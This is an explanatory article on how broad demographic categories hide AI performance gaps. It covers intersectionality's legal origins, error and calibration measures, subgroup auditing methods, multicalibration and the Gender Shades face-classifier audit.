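# How coarse demographic categories hide gaps in AI performance, and how intersectional analysis reveals them

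## Coarse groups, intersections and the error measures used to compare them

An AI system can have the same error rate for women as for men, and for Black people as for white people, and still fail Black women far more often than anyone else. It can also do well for "Asian" patients as a whole but badly for one Asian ethnic group. Checking results only for broad groups will miss both failures.

Suppose a hospital tests a program that looks for a lung disease on X-rays. A thousand patients in the test have the disease: 400 white men, 400 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. The program misses 120 of them, or 12%. It misses 12% of the men, 12% of the women, 12% of the Black patients and 12% of the white patients, and a report with only those four figures would raise no alarm. But the 120 missed patients are 58 white men, 38 white women, 2 Black men and 22 Black women, so the program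 misses 2% of sick Black men and 22% of sick Black women. These figures are invented, and differences between subgroups would not cancel out this neatly in practice, but even partial cancelling is enough to hide a problem.

### Crossing and splitting

A coarse group is a broad category, such as "women", "Black" or "Asian", whose members a system may serve differently. A performance gap is the difference between two groups on a stated performance measure. Coarse groups hide gaps in two ways, each with its own remedy.

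In the X-ray example, the hospital knows every patient's sex and race but reports results only by sex and by race separately, which is single-attribute evaluation. Intersectional evaluation addresses this by reporting results for each combination of attributes. A subgroup defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women, is an intersection. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a model that satisfies a fairness measure on each attribute separately but treats some intersection inequitably.

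Crossing attributes does not separate distinct populations that a single category has merged. If a hospital's form has one box for "Asian", crossing race with sex yields Asian women and Asian men, but each group still mixes patients of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent. The remedy is to split the category into finer ones, called granular groups. What the categories mean is disputed. *CIFA* (2026), a proposal for auditing face-analysis systems, uses the related term "hidden stratification" for high overall performance that conceals weak performance on an important subgroup.

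Crossing categories needs only a new tabulation of columns that the hospital already has, but splitting a category needs information that perhaps nobody collected. No later analysis can recover a patient's ethnicity from a ticked box marked "Asian". Both remedies leave smaller groups, which makes the estimates less reliable. Although crossing is easier, it is not yet routine. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), a study of fairness methods for clinical machine learning, reports that researchers still evaluate most such methods on one demographic attribute at a time.

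### Where the idea of intersectionality comes from

The term "intersectionality" comes from American employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) criticized the "single-axis framework", which treats race and sex as separate lines of disadvantage. She argued that courts had Black men in mind in race cases and white women in mind in sex cases. She also observed that people who say "Blacks and women" would more naturally say "Blacks and white women" or "Black men and all women" if they meant to include Black women.

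Her leading example was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors and their union over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the case, set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. Other women had made seats and upholstery in the cushion room, but none of them was Black. GM then hired Black women for production work: 6 in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 the plant employed 155 Black women in a workforce of about 8,500, in a metropolitan area where Black women made up nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 a recession led GM to cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union contract required it to lay off the most recent hires first, and the layoffs reached workers hired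 as far back as May 1968. Every Black woman at the plant except the janitor lost her job.

The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in employment by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A federal district court ruled in 1976 that they could allege "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both." It then considered the two claims separately. GM had hired women, all of them white, before the Act took effect, so in the court's view the seniority system could not be carrying forward any past sex discrimination. The court held that the race claim belonged with another race suit already pending against GM, and when the judge in that suit refused to join the two, the court dismissed the case. It also worried that a combined claim would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the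 mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

Accounts of the case often leave out the appeal, in which the Eighth Circuit wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the district court's single-axis reasoning. It still upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims over the layoffs, but on a different ground, because the Supreme Court had meanwhile ruled that the Act protects a neutral seniority system even where it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. It sent the race claim back for another look. Three years later, the Fifth Circuit rejected the district court's logic outright in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). A Black woman had lost a promotion to a Black man at an agency where women held 16 of 36 supervisory posts. The trial judge had looked at race and sex separately and found no discrimination on either count. The appeals judges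 agreed that race alone could not explain the decision, since the man who got the job was Black. But they held that an employer's fair treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant to a claim that it discriminates against Black women. They relied partly on the statute's use of "or" in its list of forbidden grounds, and on the House of Representatives' refusal to insert the word "solely" before "sex".

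*Jefferies* did not much reassure Crenshaw. She thought even the sympathetic courts treated Black women's claims as a departure from a standard case. She noted that a white man who sues for "reverse discrimination" also brings a combined claim. He cannot base it on race alone, because white women do not suffer the treatment he complains of, or on sex alone, because Black men do not suffer it either. She had found no court that rejected such a claim for combining race and sex.

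In another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. From 1976 to 1979, white men held 70% to 77% of first-level supervisory posts and Black women held 0% to 2.2%. The courts would not let her represent all women, because she had complained only of discrimination against her as a Black woman. She therefore could not use the company's overall figures on sex and had to rely on figures for Black women alone. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have brought their number up to what one would expect by chance, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. An auditor who tests an AI system on a few dozen people from an intersection has the same problem, because the sample can be too small to establish a gap.

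### What the term meant, and what it means in AI testing

Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person may be hit by cars from one road or several, and it is not always possible to tell which driver caused the harm. She wrote that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they experience the combined effects of race and sex discrimination, and sometimes they are discriminated against specifically as Black women, in ways that are not the sum of the two.

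The last two possibilities roughly match a statistical distinction. Error rates may rise for women and for Black people, and Black women may simply bear both increases. Or their rate may differ from what the separate effects of sex and race predict, and the difference is called the interaction. Even without an interaction, Black women can be badly served because the two increases add up. In the X-ray example, neither sex nor race makes a difference by itself, so the separate effects predict a miss rate of 12% for Black women. Their actual rate is 22%, and the remaining 10 percentage points are interaction.

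Beyond this, the resemblance is weaker. Crenshaw was writing about law, feminist theory, antiracist politics and how institutions shape people's lives. She argued that including Black women in an existing analytical structure would not be enough to solve the problem, and adding a row for Black women to a table of error rates comes very close to doing only that. Boufaied and colleagues asked six language models multiple-choice questions about people described by race and gender, or by race and social class. They say their "intersectional fairness" captures only a narrower, quantitatively observable aspect of Crenshaw's concept, which is whether a model behaves differently across combined groups. Even on that question, the results were mixed. When the questions supplied enough information to settle the answer, models did better on race-and-class items that fitted a stereotype, while five of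 the six did better on race-and-gender items that went against one. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of the AI fairness literature, concludes that most of the papers it covers equate intersectionality with fairness between subgroups. It argues that this turns a question about power into a purely technical one, though it does not reject subgroup comparisons.

Only the narrow sense matters for measuring performance. An intersectional evaluation can show that a system fails one group more than another. Why it does so and what anyone owes the people it fails are separate questions.

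### Counting errors

Most of the measures start from a count. In an invented example, a hospital score rates how likely each patient is to deteriorate overnight and flags those at high risk. The table gives the results for two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, flagged (true positives) | 80 | 16 |
| Deteriorated, not flagged (false negatives) | 20 | 4 |
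| Stayed stable, flagged (false positives) | 90 | 98 |
| Stayed stable, not flagged (true negatives) | 810 | 882 |

The base rate is how often the outcome occurs, which is 10% in Group A (100 of 1,000 patients) and 2% in Group B. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives, here all the patients who deteriorated, that the score missed. It is 20% in both groups (20 of 100 in Group A and 4 of 20 in Group B). Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, here all the patients who stayed stable, that the score wrongly flagged. It is 10% in both groups (90 of 900 in Group A and 98 of 980 in Group B).

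The false positive rate can be very different from the share of alarms that are false, though the two are easily confused. In Group A, 80 of the 170 flagged patients deteriorated, a precision of 47%. In Group B, 16 of 114 did, a precision of 14%. The score has identical error rates in the two groups, yet 86% of its alarms are false in Group B, compared with 53% in Group A, because so few patients in Group B are ill.

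All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the system reports a high risk or, in face recognition, a match. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer people but flag more by mistake. A gap between groups can therefore grow or shrink with the threshold, and an error rate reported without one means little. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the choice of threshold in medicine should depend on the harm each type of error does. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5%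 to 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Group A has 100 patients who deteriorated and 900 who did not, which makes 90,000 possible pairs. An AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the patient who deteriorated had the higher score in 81,000 of them. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike an error rate, the AUROC of a coarse group is not an average of its subgroups' values.

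AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) at every threshold. Precision falls when the outcome is rare, so AUPRC tends to rise and fall with the base rate. A random ranking would score about 0.10 in Group A and about 0.02 in Group B. A gap in AUPRC between groups may therefore reflect only a difference in base rates. Some researchers prefer AUPRC for rare outcomes because they think AUROC makes a model look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that the two numbers differ because they measure different things and that AUPRC has no clear interpretation.

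Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated score assigns patients a 20% risk of deterioration, about 20 in 100 of them will deteriorate. AUROC and AUPRC cannot detect poor calibration because they depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave both measures unchanged, but clinicians following the model would then avoid extensive surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer. A score can also be calibrated for a coarse group but not for the subgroups within it. Suppose a score predicts a 20% risk for everyone in a group made up of two equal halves, and 10% of one half and 30% of the other deteriorate. The score is calibrated for the whole group, but it overestimates the risk in the first half and underestimates it in the second.

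### Who bears the error

In a face search, police or border officers compare a photograph with a database of many faces. The relevant false positive measure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for someone not in the database that still return a match above the threshold. The person at risk from a false match is whoever in the database most resembles the photograph, and they may be questioned or arrested over a crime they had nothing to do with. When a police search misses a suspect who is in the database, the error mostly harms victims and investigators. At an airport gate that checks travelers against a passenger list, a miss harms the traveler, who has to queue for a manual check.

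For a triage score, false negatives matter more than false positives, the reverse of a police face search. A patient the score misses waits while the illness gets worse. A false alarm takes a nurse's time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary test, although too many false alarms may lead staff to ignore the score, which harms sick patients as well. Van Calster and colleagues judge that false negatives are typically the more serious error in medicine. A raised false positive rate therefore puts a group in far more danger from a police face search than from a triage score, for which the first rate to check is the share of the group's sick patients that the score missed.

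## Why an average over a broad group can conceal a failing subgroup

The error rate of a broad group is the average of the rates of the subgroups inside it, weighted by their size. If the subgroups have shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and error rates e₁, e₂ and so on, the group's rate is

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Suppose a system errs on 5% of women, and one woman in ten belongs to a particular subgroup. The error rate in that subgroup can be as high as 50%, because errors on half of that tenth would account for the whole 5%. In general, if a group's error rate is e and a subgroup makes up a share w of the group, the subgroup's error rate can be as high as e/w, or 100% if e/w is more than 1.

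| Subgroup's share of the group | Group error rate 1% | Group error rate 5% | Group error rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| One tenth | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| One twentieth | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| One hundredth | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A subgroup's error rate can equal e/w only if the system makes no mistakes on the rest of the group. If it errs on 3% of the other women, the subgroup's rate is 23%, still more than four times the published figure. A low error rate for a broad group is therefore good evidence about subgroups that make up much of it, but very weak evidence about small ones.

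A false negative rate counts only actual positives, so each subgroup's weight in the average is its share of those, not its share of people. In the hospital score example, each group had 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorated in Group A and 20 in Group B. The score missed 20% of these patients in each group, so it also misses 20% if the hospital merges the groups (24 of 120). But the merged rate would also be 20% if the score missed 4 patients in Group A and all 20 in Group B. Group B has half the patients but only a sixth of the weight. Similarly, a subgroup in which nearly everyone is ill has little influence on the false positive rate.

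### When an average reverses a comparison

Comparing two broad groups means comparing two averages, which may weight their subgroups differently. Suppose a program checks scans for a disease in 1,000 women and 1,000 men who all have it, and younger patients' scans are harder to read.

| | Women missed | Men missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| 60 and over | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
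| All ages | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

The program is worse for women than for men in both age bands, but it looks better for women overall because most of the men are in the age band with the harder scans. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* entry gives the example of a treatment associated with a higher recovery rate among all patients, but a lower one among men and among women.

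The reversal cannot happen if both groups have the same mix of subgroups. If half the women and half the men were under 60, the program would miss 20% of women and 15% of men, and the overall gap would be 5 points, as it is in each age band. The overall figures in the table are correct, and the program does miss more men than women. But a woman who wants to know whether it would work as well for her as for a man her age needs the comparison within age bands.

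### When every single-attribute rate is equal

Even when all the groups have the same mix, equal averages can hide large differences. In the next table, the four combinations of sex and race are equally common.

| Error rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| White | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The error rate is 10% for men, women, Black people and white people, although the system makes all its errors on Black men and white women. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) described a more extreme case, a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of the people of each race and each gender, but no Black women. They noted that such fairness gerrymandering can be deliberate or accidental.

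The error rates of the four cells cannot be worked out from a single-attribute report, even if the size of each cell is known. The overall rate, the rate for women and the rate for Black people give only three constraints on four unknowns. The rates for men and for white people add no further constraint because they follow from the other three. In the table, raising the rates for Black women and white men and lowering the other two by the same number of points would not change any reported figure.

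If people are classified by k attributes with two values each, there are 2^k subgroups, but the overall rate and the single-attribute rates provide only k + 1 independent numbers. Three attributes give 8 subgroups and 4 numbers. Ten attributes give 1,024 subgroups and 11 numbers, so 1,013 quantities remain undetermined, although every subgroup's rate must still lie between 0% and 100%.

Reporting error rates for every pair of attributes helps, but it can still hide a failing subgroup. Suppose a system errs on 20% of the people who belong to exactly two, or to none, of the categories "female", "Black" and "over 60", and never errs on anyone else. If all eight combinations are the same size, the error rate for Black women is 10%, the average of 20% for those aged 60 or under and 0% for those over 60. Every other group defined by two of the attributes also has a 10% error rate. The gaps appear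 only when the auditor breaks the results down by all three attributes at once.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, worked out when single-attribute results are enough to calculate intersectional unfairness, which they measured as the ratio between two groups' chances of receiving the same decision. Multiplying the ratios for separate attributes gives the intersectional ratio if the attributes are statistically independent both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. Under those conditions, a system that flags women 1.5 times as often as men, and Black people 1.4 times as often as white people, flags Black women 2.1 times as often as white men. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women breaks the second condition, because every Black person it accepts is a man and every white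 person it accepts is a woman. Molina and Loiseau say real data almost never meet these conditions exactly. They also derived looser bounds that depend on how far the attributes are from independence.

### Interaction, and why its size depends on the scale

The one quantity that single-attribute rates leave open in a two-by-two table is the interaction. Suppose a system errs on 2% of white men, 6% of white women and 8% of Black men. The rate is 4 points higher for white women than for white men, and 6 points higher for Black men than for white men. If the two increases simply add up, the rate for Black women will be 2 + 4 + 6 = 12%. If it is actually 18%, the interaction is 6 percentage points. The general formula is

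p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

where p₁₁ is the rate for people with both attributes, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates for people with only one, and p₀₀ is the rate for people with neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses this formula for patients who receive two treatments at once.

The formula compares every group with one reference group, here white men. In the earlier X-ray example, the program missed 14.5% of white men, 9.5% of white women, 2% of Black men and 22% of Black women, so the formula gives an interaction of 25 points. The earlier calculation gave 10 points because it compared Black women's 22% with the 12% that the averages for women and for Black people would predict. Both calculations are legitimate, and when the sexes have the same racial mix, as in that sample, one gives zero whenever the other does. But a reader who compares interactions from two studies has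 to check which calculation each used.

The choice of scale can change the sign of an interaction as well as its size. In the example with rates of 2%, 6% and 8%, white women have 3 times the rate of white men, and Black men have 4 times the rate of white men. If these ratios multiplied, Black women would have 12 times the rate of white men, or 24%. Their rate is 18%, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale (18/24, or 0.75, where 1 would mean no interaction), but it is positive on the additive scale. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, warns that the direction of an interaction can change in this way.

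At least one of the two scales will show an interaction unless one of the attributes makes no difference on its own. For neither scale to show one, p₁₁ would have to equal both p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀ and p₁₀p₀₁/p₀₀, which is possible only if (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the same rule for causes of disease. A finding of "an interaction between race and sex" therefore means little unless the researchers name the scale.

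The ratio scale has another drawback for audits, because the result can depend on whether the auditor counts errors or successes. The accuracies in the example are 98%, 94%, 92% and 82%. If ratios of accuracy multiply, Black women should have an accuracy of about 88%, so their actual 82% is worse than expected. If ratios of error rates multiply, they should have an error rate of 24%, so their actual 18% is better than expected. On the additive scale, the result is the same either way, with 6 points more error or 6 points less accuracy than expected. The additive scale also shows directly how many extra errors occur. Among 1,000 Black women, the system makes 180 errors, 60 more than expected from the separate effects.

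*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) discusses arguments for both the additive and ratio scales. *Annual Research Review* reports general agreement that the additive scale suits public health, where the number of people affected matters. It prefers ratios for studying how one risk factor acts on another. An audit is closer to the public health case.

Single-attribute gaps can also understate the gap between intersectional groups when the attributes don't interact. Suppose a system erred on 2% of white men, 6% of white women, 8% of Black men and 12% of Black women, so that the effects of race and gender simply added up. If the four groups were the same size, the system would err on 9% of women and 5% of men, and on 10% of Black people and 4% of white people. The single-attribute gaps would be 4 and 6 points, but the gap between Black women and white men would be 10. *Understanding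 unequal ageing*, on health in later life, similarly argues that some scholars have wrongly treated the absence of an interaction as evidence against intersectionality, although large health differences between intersections come mostly from effects that add up.

### Searching for the worst-served subgroup

With two binary attributes, an auditor can report results for all four combinations. But Molina and Loiseau note that many real applications have 10 to 20 attributes on which discrimination is forbidden, and a dataset will probably have few or no people in some of the combinations. Kearns and colleagues proposed instead having a program search a large collection of subgroups for the one with the worst fairness violation.

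"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering: Auditing and Learning for Subgroup Fairness" weights a subgroup's error gap by the subgroup's size. For false positives, let α be the share of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and is truly negative, and let β be the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate. A classifier passes if α × β is no more than a chosen limit for every subgroup tested. With a limit of 0.01, the classifier fails if a subgroup with an α of 20% has a rate 6 points from the overall rate (0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012). A subgroup with an α of 2% would not make it fail, even with a rate 40 points away (0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008).

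Kearns and colleagues considered only groups with a simple description in terms of protected attributes, such as people who share a combination of values, or everyone for whom a weighted sum of the attributes exceeds some cutoff. They did so because no one can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups, and because if every possible subgroup counted, any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong.

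Molina and Loiseau object that this weighting allows very unfair treatment of tiny subgroups, which most people would not want from such a measure. They prefer to judge a classifier by how it treats its worst-treated subgroup, whatever that group's size, but they admit that this is often impossible to estimate. Some researchers fill gaps in the data by assuming in advance how decisions are distributed in each group, but this assumption makes an unobserved group look fairly treated even though it may fare worst. Molina and Loiseau compromise by limiting the probability that two people drawn at random belong to groups whose treatment differs by more than a set amount. This also gives small groups little weight, so it does not really answer their objection.

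Searching for a badly treated subgroup is a prediction problem. If a classifier treats a subgroup differently, membership in that subgroup helps predict the classifier's decisions. For the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, the rule "accepted if a Black man, otherwise rejected" predicts 75% of decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on data that may follow no simple rule. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm solves this quickly in every case, even when the subgroups are simple combinations of attributes. The amount of data is a smaller obstacle, because the weighting by size lets the auditor ignore the groups with the least data. In practice, ordinary learning methods often find good rules,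 and an auditor can use them.

Kearns and colleagues also used the search to train fairer classifiers, by having two programs play against each other:

1. The Learner fits a classifier that makes as few errors as possible.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. If it is above the limit, the Auditor attaches a penalty to that subgroup.
3. The Learner fits a new classifier that minimizes errors plus the average of the penalties so far.
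4. The Auditor searches again, this time checking the average behavior of all the Learner's classifiers so far, and the cycle repeats until the results settle down.

The method produces a collection of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each decision. One version provably gets close to the best possible solution in a reasonable number of steps, provided each player can solve its own task perfectly. The Auditor's task is the hard problem described above. Kearns and colleagues tested a simpler version, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

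Researchers trained classifiers to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, while protecting subgroups defined by 18 mostly racial characteristics. Always predicting a low rate would be wrong 30% of the time. The trained classifiers ranged from about 12% error with a worst fairness violation of 0.025 to about 21% error with no violation. The test was limited because the data described communities rather than individuals, and the researchers measured the results on the same data they used for training.

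"No violation" also means only that the Auditor found none. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) replaced the Auditor with a solver that can prove it has found the worst subgroup. On five Californian census datasets, the solver consistently found subgroups with notably larger violations than the method of Kearns and colleagues did, even when both searched the same type of subgroup. A classifier can therefore pass the older audit and still break the limit. One dataset had 12 protected attributes, whose values, alone or in combination, define about 56 million possible subgroups. But while training fair classifiers, the solver had to impose explicit limits on at most 47 subgroups, because the limits on the worst ones also kept the others within the limit. On new data, violations for subgroups that combine attribute values were usually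 slightly above the limit.

### Calibration inside every subgroup

Average calibration can hide subgroup errors, just as average error rates can. The earlier score predicts a 20% risk for everyone in a group whose two halves have true risks of 10% and 30%, so it is right on average but wrong for each half. A hospital that treats patients with scores above 25% would treat nobody in this group, although half of them should qualify. With a 15% threshold, it would treat everyone, including the half whose risk is only 10%.

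*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration. A predictor is α-calibrated for a group if, after excluding at most a share α of the group's members, the average true risk of those who receive each prediction is within α of that prediction. It is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and the collection can be very large, for example every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can describe.

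Their algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone. Within each group, it checks each set of people who share a prediction, and if the set's average outcome differs too much from that prediction, it shifts the prediction for that set. It stops when no set needs correcting. In the example, suppose the collection contains the whole group and its two halves. The algorithm first lowers everyone's prediction to 20%, the whole group's average risk. It then lowers the prediction to 10% for one half and raises it to 30% for the other. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true risks, and here the mean squared difference falls from 0.10 to 0.01, then to 0.005, then to zero. The algorithm must eventually stop because each correction lowers this difference by at least a minimum amount and it cannot fall below zero.

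Multicalibration also treats group size differently from the measure that Kearns and colleagues used. Each group in the collection must make up at least a minimum share of the population, and all of them get the same tolerance. If the minimum is 5%, a group with 6% of the population has the same protection as the majority, while a group with 4% has no guarantee. Under their measure, the product α × β, the permitted gap widens gradually as the group shrinks.

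Multicalibration has much the same computational limits. The algorithm has to check every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, so a much faster method is possible only for collections of groups with a helpful structure. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly with the precision required. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that the best possible method needs a number of examples proportional to about 1/ε³ for an error of ε, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The lower bound that follows from ordinary calibration is 1/ε², which would mean four times as much.

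Unlike equalizing error rates, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. The true risks are multicalibrated, so correcting predictions toward multicalibration also moves them toward the truth. But the true risks do not usually produce equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast made a year ahead, which gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecast was as good as it could be, but it gave the dry days in A an 80% chance of rain and those in B only 20%. They conclude that unequal false positive or false negative rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. They also accept that someone might want to equalize the rates anyway, for instance to make up for past disadvantage that affects the true risks.

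Multicalibration cannot correct bias in how outcomes were recorded, and it protects only groups that the data can identify. This may exclude ethnic groups that a hospital has merged under "Asian".

### Measures that do not average

When a coarse group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. A group's AUROC, however, can fall outside the range of its subgroups' AUROCs. Suppose a group consists of two subgroups of 1,000 people each, one with a base rate of 10% and the other with a base rate of 90%. A score gives everyone in the first subgroup 0.1 and everyone in the second 0.9. Within each subgroup all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. When the subgroups are merged, the AUROC is 0.90, because most of the positives are in the high-scoring subgroup and most of the negatives are in the low-scoring one.

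| Positive case from | Negative case from | Number of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk subgroup | Low-risk subgroup | 90,000 | 50% (all ties) |
| High-risk subgroup | High-risk subgroup | 90,000 | 50% (all ties) |
| High-risk subgroup | Low-risk subgroup | 810,000 | 100% |
| Low-risk subgroup | High-risk subgroup | 10,000 | 0% |

The merged AUROC of 0.90 is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative. In 82% of these pairs, the two members come from different subgroups, so the pair counts toward neither subgroup's own AUROC. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a measure for such pairs, the xAUC, which is the probability that a random positive from one group has a higher score than a random negative from another. In the example, the xAUC is 1 when the positives come from one subgroup and 0 when they come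 from the other. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), on bias in clinical machine learning, reports both measures, because the AUROC within a group captures only the ranking errors between its own members.

An overall figure can also understate performance within subgroups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that inconsistent rankings between subgroups can lower the overall AUC even if the score works well inside each one. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) constructed an extreme case with three groups of equal size, each half positive. Negatives score 4 and positives 5 in the first group, 8 and 9 in the second, and 12 and 13 in the third. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in every group but only 0.67 when the groups are merged,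 because negatives in higher-scoring groups outrank positives in lower-scoring ones.

Whether the merged figure or the subgroup figures matter depends on how people use the score. A hospital that calls patients in order from a single ranked list needs the ranking across subgroups to be right. But if two clinics each serve one subgroup and rank only their own patients, the score is useless to both, despite its merged AUROC of 0.90.

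Merging groups can also change which of two scores looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared their perfect-within-groups score with another whose AUROC is about 0.71 in every group and every mixture. Their score does better in each group and in any mixture of two groups, where its AUROC never falls below 0.75, but worse when the three groups are mixed equally. They then looked for such reversals in real data, using 35 methods of estimating when a language model's answers are unreliable, on four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons, one method did better than another on all four sets but worse on some mixture of them. Adjusting each method's scores to have the same distribution on every question set removed all 66 reversals, but it can also discard real information about which groups are at higher risk.

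## Audits of commercial face classifiers by gender and skin type

The best-known measurement of a gap between intersectional groups comes from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three online services in April and May 2017, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Each service took a picture and returned the label "male" or "female". None of the companies' documentation reported its classifier's accuracy on the existing test sets for the task.

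### A test set of parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, began by checking the gender and skin type of the people in two existing sets of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a set made for testing gender and age classifiers. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A classifier that got all 22 wrong and everyone else right would have been 95.6% accurate.

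They therefore built a new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament and whose populations were at opposite ends of the range of skin color. Politicians were also useful because they are public figures whose photographs were free to use.

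A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) and which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of appearances. They then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because a skin type judged from a photograph may easily be off by one. They labeled gender from names, titles and appearance. This gave about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men.

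### The error rates

The table gives the misclassification rate, the share of each group whose gender the service got wrong.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 567 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 703 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
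| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM did best on lighter-skinned men, while Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors, depending on the service. Lighter-skinned men were 30.3% of the people and accounted for at most 2.4% of the errors.

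Microsoft's column shows how the averages conceal this. Its four intersections, weighted by size, average back to the overall figure:

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 6.3%

A customer who saw only the service's overall accuracy of about 94% would not have known that it was right every time for lighter-skinned men but wrong one time in five for darker-skinned women.

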